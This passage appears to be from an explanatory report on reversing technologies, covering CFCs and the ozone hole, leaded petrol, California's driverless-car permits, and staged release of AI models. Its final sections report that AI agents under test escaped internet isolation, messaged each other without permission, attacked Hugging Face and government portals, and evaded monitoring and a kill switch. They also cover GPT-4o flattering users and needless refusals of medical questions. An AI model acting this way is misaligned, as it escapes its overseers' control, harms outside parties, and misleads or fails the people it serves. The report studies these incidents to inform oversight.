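In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by almost 40% in about a decade. The Survey had been measuring ozone there since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. No computer model had predicted the ozone hole, because the modellers had left out reactions on polar cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but official estimates had put serious damage much too far in the future.

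Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still investigating the cause of the ozone hole when they signed, and within months measurements from research aircraft confirmed the role of chlorine. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits without negotiating a new agreement. By 1992 they had replaced the 50% cut with a ban on production in rich countries from 1996, apart from a few exempt uses.

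The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and every country eventually did. A fund helps developing countries pay for the change. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for its next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The Secretariat also says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

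Replacing CFCs created another problem, because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs as well.

### Stopping a practice and undoing its effects

Governments withdrew both leaded petrol and CFCs at a bearable cost, so both were reversible in the sense used so far. But their effects could not be reversed within a lifetime, if at all.

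CFCs build up because the atmosphere removes them slowly. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 tonnes of a gas and removes 1% of it a year, while factories emit 5 tonnes a year. The total then grows by 4 tonnes a year. If the factories halve their emissions, it still grows by 1.5 tonnes. If they stop emitting it, half of the gas is still there 69 years later. The atmosphere removes one of the most common CFCs at about this rate, so the 50% cut agreed in 1987 could not have stopped the build-up. Old refrigerators and foam also kept leaking CFCs after factories stopped producing the gases.

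Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. WMO's recovery dates come from the UN-backed assessment of 2022 and assume that governments keep their present policies.

| Region | Return to the ozone levels of 1980 |
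|---|---|
| Antarctic | about 2066 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Rest of the world | 2040 |

Cassella (2026) reports in *NASA Confirms* that the Antarctic hole could recover slightly later, by the 2070s. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

The weather makes this recovery hard to see. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. If chlorine had still been at its 2000 level, the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger. Someone who compared only 2025 and 2026 would conclude that the treaty was failing.

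Lead leaves the blood much faster than CFCs leave the atmosphere. Shanghai began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997, when 57.8% of its children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share fell to 25.7% a year later and to 5.8% by 2006. But bones store lead for decades, and *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life* notes that people who grew up with leaded petrol still carry lead in their bodies. Lead also stays in the soil beside old roads. The ozone layer will probably heal, but a child whose brain was damaged by lead does not recover the lost ability when sales end.

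### Why one warning worked sooner

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, but signing it did not end production. People often contrast those 13 years with the 70 that Americans took to get rid of leaded petrol, which overstates the treaty's success.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1923 | 1930 |
| Warning of wide public harm | 1925 | 1974 |
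| First national limit in the US on these grounds | 1973 | 1978 |
| Clear evidence of harm | 1979 | 1985 |
| End in the US, with exceptions | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 1996 |

The feedback lag, from introduction to clear evidence, was almost the same for leaded petrol and CFCs, at 56 and 55 years. The choice of dates is partly a matter of judgement, but the lag can hardly explain why people took so much longer to deal with lead once they had been warned. They took another 71 years after a warning that came in the second year, whereas they dealt with CFCs in about 22 years after being unaware of the danger for 44.

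Substitutes explain some of this, though lead had one from the start. Midgley and his colleagues had prevented knocking by mixing alcohol into petrol, but this took far more alcohol than lead, and they could not patent it. Refiners and carmakers then built their plants and engines around lead, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Drivers wanted the performance, but they were not attached to lead itself in the way that some users are attached to particular AI models. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements for CFCs, whereas Ethyl's main business was lead and it had much less to gain from a change. By 1986 American CFC producers supported international limits, partly because a purely American rule would have helped their foreign competitors.

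Few companies made either product. Five American firms produced CFCs in the mid-1980s, and Ethyl was the only seller of the lead additive for more than twenty years. Having few producers makes a ban easier to enforce, since inspectors have few factories to watch. It also makes it easier for an industry to fund most of the research on its own product, as the lead industry did.

Visible evidence probably mattered more. Satellite maps of the ozone hole were easy to understand, and everyone lived under the same atmosphere, whereas lead lowered test scores by amounts that no family could detect. But the hole became visible only because British scientists had kept measuring ozone for 28 years, and nobody who sold CFCs controlled their data or their budget. Patterson was just as independent, but he had no authority, and the Public Health Service, which had more influence, relied on Kehoe.

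Neither product went through real gradual deployment, because nobody was required to look for harm before sales grew. These cases are therefore evidence only against the idea that slow spread is protective in itself. The time that slow spread gives people helps only if someone independent is measuring the effects and someone with power is willing to act on the results. Luck matters too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the world might have had a severe ozone hole by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

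### Keeping watch after a ban

Independent measurement has remained necessary since the ban. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Governments at the November 2026 meeting discussed a similar gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that countries report and the amount scientists find in the air.

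A more serious problem comes from an exemption that the treaty's drafters considered harmless. They allowed factories to keep using ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, raw materials that are converted into other products. They assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the typical leakage at 3.6%. Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times as high as they would have been with 0.5% leakage and no growth in production.

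Reimann calculates that if leakage continues at this rate, it will delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts full recovery at around 2073 in that case. Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s and worked on the new study, calls the feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. Governments can still fix the problem because the treaty lets them change the rules as evidence comes in.

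Future decisions about the ozone layer may rest on less evidence. The WMO warned in September 2026 that scientists are losing the ability to track the layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At the November meeting, governments discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. They acknowledged that the gaps were important but could not agree on how host countries would run the stations, and postponed the decision.

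## Driverless cars under step-by-step permits

Driverless cars are the clearest example so far of governments letting artificial intelligence onto the market in steps, under permits they can withdraw. In California, a company must test its cars, report what goes wrong and obtain a new permit before it removes the driver or charges a fare. The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs faced no such requirements. Regulators and companies have reversed course several times, most recently in November 2026, when Waymo, the largest American operator, took its driverless cars off every freeway in the country.

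### From a test driver to a paid ride

Two state agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

| Stage | What the DMV requires first | What the Commission can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver and proof of insurance | Free rides |
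| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | Free rides |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Paid rides |

These mileages apply to cars, and heavy lorries need ten times as many miles. The California DMV introduced the mileage requirements in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 2018 rules had the same kinds of permit but did not require a set number of test miles for each. A company must now also submit a safety case, which sets out the evidence that its cars are safe enough. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) reports that a company needs an amended permit to change any of seven things, from the level of automation to the days of operation. To get one, it must update its safety case and complete another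 25,000 miles of testing.

Few companies reach the final permit stage. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies had permission to test with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit to test without one, and three a permit to deploy driverless cars.

Companies must report crashes, miles driven, system failures, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Until 2026 the state required crash reports only for cars still in testing, so the requirement ended just as the cars began to carry paying passengers. Companies sent the reports anyway, and federal rules also required them. But the DMV learned about blocked streets mainly from social media and the news. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, though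 the rules set no penalty.

### A death in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber loaded them onto lorries and took them to Arizona, which required no permit and whose governor welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and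 the test driver was looking at a phone.

Eight days later the governor suspended Uber's testing in Arizona. The company had already stopped its tests elsewhere, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020. Federal investigators later criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. The case shows how competition between states can weaken a permit system, since a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. But Herzberg might have died even under California's permit, because it also relied on a test driver to catch the software's mistakes, and people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention.

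### How Cruise lost its permits

California has also withdrawn permits. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV took away the company's permit to test without a driver. Because of tiny rounding errors, the software had wrongly registered the car as being in the wrong place and shut down while the car was moving. Pony.ai corrected the code, and about a year later the DMV let it resume testing with a safety driver.

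Cruise, owned by General Motors, was a much larger operator. San Francisco officials had been collecting emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic as evidence, and in January 2023 they asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, which had the power to decide, to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially across the city. In August 2023 the Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days Cruise cars had frozen at junctions, obstructed emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

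On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended before the dragging, and that the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging when the video failed to play properly. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later the company stopped running its driverless cars nationwide.

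Cruise never got those permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The reversal caused the public little disruption, because passengers could take a taxi or a Waymo. It is more worrying that the regulator depended on the company for its evidence, and that Cruise cars kept driving with the same software for three weeks after the crash.

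The legislature and the DMV learned from these problems. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet or restrict the fleet to certain roads, hours or weather, without suspending the whole permit.

### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing there. In May 2026 people filmed its cars driving through freeway construction zones, and Waymo suspended the trips. It then recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its whole American fleet, after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The recall was a software update. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July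 that the cars were about to return to freeways.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did this by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covers only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The company says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

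Waymo's pause on freeway trips was in force on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) described it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. The company must now show the DMV that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo says it is working with officials to resume the trips. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) notes that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

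The DMV acted on incidents that caused no injuries and withdrew only part of Waymo's permission, as aviation regulators do with twin-engine aircraft over oceans. It was less successful at judging whether the problem had been fixed, since Waymo's cars entered a construction zone again just over three months after they returned to the freeways.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

It is natural to ask how far a driverless car must travel before anyone can call it as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked this out for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013 crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If *F* is the number of deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, testers need a distance at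 which that chance has fallen to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of going that far without a death. Because driverless cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tests.

| What the test would show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
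|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

They concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone before they sell rides. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, the 275 million miles would take about 12.5 years, and the 11 billion about 500. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. A fleet of Waymo's present size, driving the same hours at the same speed, could cover 275 million miles in about four months. But a company can build such a fleet only after its cars are allowed on the roads, so regulators have to decide before that proof exists. Downer found the same problem in the certification of airliners.

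The 100,000 miles of driving that California requires provide very little evidence about how often a car will injure or kill people. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 46% chance of completing 100,000 miles without injuring anyone. The requirement can expose a car that constantly stops or brakes for no reason, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to judge other risks.

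### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

Chance cannot explain a difference in injuries that large. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 208 reported injuries over the same distance. It is more reasonable to worry about the comparison, because Waymo chose it. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check Waymo's crashes, but many minor injuries are missing from police reports, and analysts have to estimate how many. One estimate raises the human rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. If Waymo had made a correction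 of that size and it was entirely wrong, the 82% reduction would fall to 76%. That error would not overturn the result, although an independent analysis would still be better.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even zero deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. The California State Assembly says companies had reported two deaths in crashes involving automated vehicles between 2021 and June 2026, but it does not break them down by company. If both involved Waymo cars, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 44% chance of two or fewer deaths. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the data on deaths cannot confirm it yet.

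An average over all roads can also hide a weakness on one kind of road. Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for only a few months of this period, so its record is mostly about city streets. Its cars may injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo says, and still not have been ready for freeway construction zones, as the DMV said.

### A record that covers old software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the mileage figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Versions no longer in use drove many of the 270 million miles. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this problem by keeping each new model close to the old ones. California requires nearly the opposite, since under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* a company must certify that it will update its driving software whenever necessary to improve safety.

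Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and its operator installs a new version of the software. If nobody is hurt, the operator needs about a week to show that the new version injures people no more often than human drivers do. It needs about 69 weeks to show the same for deaths, and it will almost certainly have changed the software again by then. So the operator can learn quite quickly whether an update has made injuries more common, but it may never know the death rate of any single version.

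The old record still has some value, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and engineers can replay past journeys in simulation to see whether the new version does worse. But the cars that entered the construction zone in November were running software that Waymo had updated to keep them out of such zones. Regulators of driverless cars do not yet have aviation's long experience in telling minor changes from major ones.

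Updates also make the cars easier to correct. Waymo can repair thousands of them remotely, whereas airlines have to modify aircraft one at a time. The drawback is that every car shares the same faults, so a situation that would make one confused human driver block a junction can make a fleet block streets across a city. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

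### Why people could reverse course

California had very few companies to regulate, and each controlled its whole fleet. Waymo could take its cars off freeways in several states by changing where the software was allowed to drive. The cars are also easy to recognise, and other drivers film them when they drive badly. Their mistakes usually hurt a few people in one place, within seconds, so the feedback lag is short. By contrast, much of the use of general-purpose AI models happens in private.

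Passengers also had other ways to travel. Few people depended on robotaxis, so the state could take them off the road without leaving residents stranded. That may change if households give up their own cars or bus companies close routes.

Central control could also weaken if companies sell driverless cars to the public. The DMV already prohibits manufacturers from letting the automated system run in a privately owned car until the owner has installed the available safety updates. This rule would preserve the power to correct the cars, though a regulator might hesitate to disable a million of them when people need them to get to work.

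### The cost of waiting

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, many because a driver was drunk, tired or distracted. If driverless cars are safer, each year of delay causes deaths that the cars would have prevented. RAND made this case in a report called *The Enemy of the Good*, which compared allowing the cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND announced the report under the title *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017).

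The reasoning is sound if the cars are safer, but regulators cannot be sure of that at the start. The benefit also depends on how many people use them. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and were 20% less deadly than human drivers, they would save about 8,000 lives a year. At Waymo's present scale, far fewer lives are at stake, since human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over its first 270 million miles. A delay now matters mainly if it postpones widespread use later. A bad crash can also postpone widespread use, as happened with Cruise.

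Kalra and Paddock recommended a middle course, with pilot projects, scheduled reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in. California's permits are fairly close to this, and the required steps need not take long. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would cover 100,000 miles in less than two days. Writing the rules took longer, with the DMV publishing its first draft in August 2024 and finishing in April 2026. Until then, it did not allow driverless heavy lorries on public roads, even for testing. If California's caution has led to deaths, that kind of delay is a more likely cause than the mileage requirements.

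## AI models: staged release, withdrawal and pauses

No permit system like California's covers general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers have mostly decided for themselves how gradually to release a model, when to withdraw it and when to stop training the next one. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within about a day, as OpenAI did in 2025. But several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still training or testing, and caution about public release would not have prevented those incidents.

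### GPT-2 and the policy of successive releases

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research organisation in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text, according to the American news site The Blaze, and at first withheld the full version. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, used to measure a model's size) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

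Between these steps, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested how convincing the text was. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. Text from the full model scored 6.91 and text from the next largest scored 6.72, so the last step added little danger from more convincing text. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in steps and checking for harm between them was close to the procedure that Morone and Woodhouse recommended.

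In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two young researchers from Brown University trained and published their own version of it, using about $50,000 worth of computing. This left OpenAI with much less to gain from withholding the model. OpenAI could have stopped at the version with 774 million parameters, but it could not have taken that version back, because anyone could download the files and keep them.

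When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters on its own computers and had customers send requests to the model, which let it watch for misuse and cut off a customer's access. The company came to defend releasing successive models as a way to help society adapt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and respond. OpenAI (2025) names this practice of successive releases, "iterative deployment", as one basis of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

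The policy makes each jump in ability smaller, but it does little to limit how quickly a model spreads. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022. The policy also needs enough time between releases for people to learn from each one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two related models about three weeks later, and it planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A few weeks is long enough to find faults that users notice at once, but far too short to find out whether years of relying on a model make people worse at their jobs.

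OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) points out that "not much about the world changed" when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. This is some evidence against sudden disruption, but it doesn't rule out gradual harm. Daily life also carried on during the seven decades when leaded petrol was damaging people's health.

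### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users shared examples over the weekend. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

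OpenAI could act this fast because the fault was obvious to anyone who read the answers, the company had kept the old version, and every copy ran on computers it controlled. Waymo can correct its cars quickly for much the same reasons. Users who had already acted on the model's advice could not undo what they had done.

OpenAI had already tried the update on a limited number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. It had also trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that flatter them. A small trial gives little protection if its organisers measure how much people like a product and the harm is that people like it too much.

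### Why GPT-4o came back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week.

GPT-4o had been on the market for only 15 months, so a product can become entrenched quickly when people grow attached to it. Some users may have been attached to the quality that made the model risky. Later that August the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide, and other families filed similar suits.

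OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. The first removal was meant to replace an old product with a new one, not to recall an unsafe one, and OpenAI might have ignored the protests if it had thought the model dangerous. Even so, customer complaints were enough to delay a withdrawal by six months, without any business or public service having to stop working.

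### Open-weight models

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept using it whatever OpenAI decided. Anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of such a model and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop offering the model and publish a safer one, but cannot delete other people's copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

The Chinese company Moonshot offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to take precautions before releasing them. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's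 33%. The 12 days before publication gave Moonshot some time to notice problems, but hardly enough to discover what criminals might eventually do with the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers that keep their best models closed, have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers would benefit if governments restricted their open rivals. Researchers and start-ups reply that wide access helps science and competition. It also lets independent researchers study a model without asking its maker, whereas nobody outside Robert Kehoe's laboratory could easily study leaded petrol. But finding a fault in an open-weight model is less useful than finding one elsewhere, because no one can correct the copies already in use.

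### Access for selected users first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them with the skill of an advanced security researcher. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. The company gave early access to organisations including Cisco, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

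Limiting who gets a model first suits this danger well. OpenAI had limited how capable the public version of GPT-2 was, but it released each version to everyone at once. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview and kept the weights, so it could still end anyone's access. The early users could also reduce the harm, because they maintained much of the software that attackers would target. The scheme gives them only as much time as Anthropic's rivals take to catch up, and OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

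Anthropic has since relaxed some of the safeguards on its public models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Regulators of recombinant DNA also loosened their rules, after expert meetings and feeding studies that outsiders could examine. Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, since it was about to sell shares to the public, but fewer needless interruptions also help doctors and students.

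### Harm before release

Staged release protects people only if a model does little harm before the public gets it. That was a safe assumption for GPT-2, which could only write text. By 2026 developers were training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. An agent can affect outside systems while its developer is still testing it.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It had meant to isolate them from the internet, but they gained access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over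 six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it to a public page.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents during training, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some messages and some unauthorised internet access |
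| 5 July | Security staff respond to a system failure that the agents had caused, and tests later resume |
| 10 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face accounts |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alarm |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The alarm came nine days after the agents got into the accounts and 68 days after the first message. By then the victim had announced the attack. Some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem in May, but the managers who handled the failure in July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI had also left some tests and training runs unmonitored because it considered other work riskier.

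The agents gained nothing from the attack. They were searching for answers to a very hard test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly inferred, from a public description of the test, that OpenAI would also check how they had found the answer.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer. Condon (2026)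 reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that these agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

Anthropic and Meta had similar trouble, reporting that their own models had escaped from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

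In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. In that respect it resembles the single engine shutdowns that aviation regulators count as warnings of a much rarer disaster. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. One shutdown is harmless because airlines keep to limits on how far their aircraft may fly from an airport, but OpenAI's agents got past the limits it set when it tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults would do far more damage.

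### OpenAI's pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI halted some of its research, mainly runs in which a model could execute code or reach the internet, and restarted each kind separately once it was better protected. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule addresses harm that can occur before release, though the research model behind the July attack had run with reduced safeguards.

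OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said the largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tried smaller ones. This applies gradual deployment to training. American utilities, by contrast, ordered 1,000-megawatt reactors in 1966 without waiting for evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's precautions required a lot of computing, with monitoring alone using about a fifth as much as the work it monitored.

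According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic took a different view that month and held that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page risk report.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after warning about the model, and limited who could use it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and later that week it suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which those models used tools. It lifted the pause on 1 October.

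According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had approved the run assuming that the model could not reach the live internet. Downer would call this an epistemic accident, since a reasonable belief had turned out to be false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured argument that each major training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI admits that it will struggle to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

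### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

On 18 November OpenAI described its current safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), frontier models, the most capable models of their time, now train without any internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects one. Staff can also stop any research job from a central system. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of their decision, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

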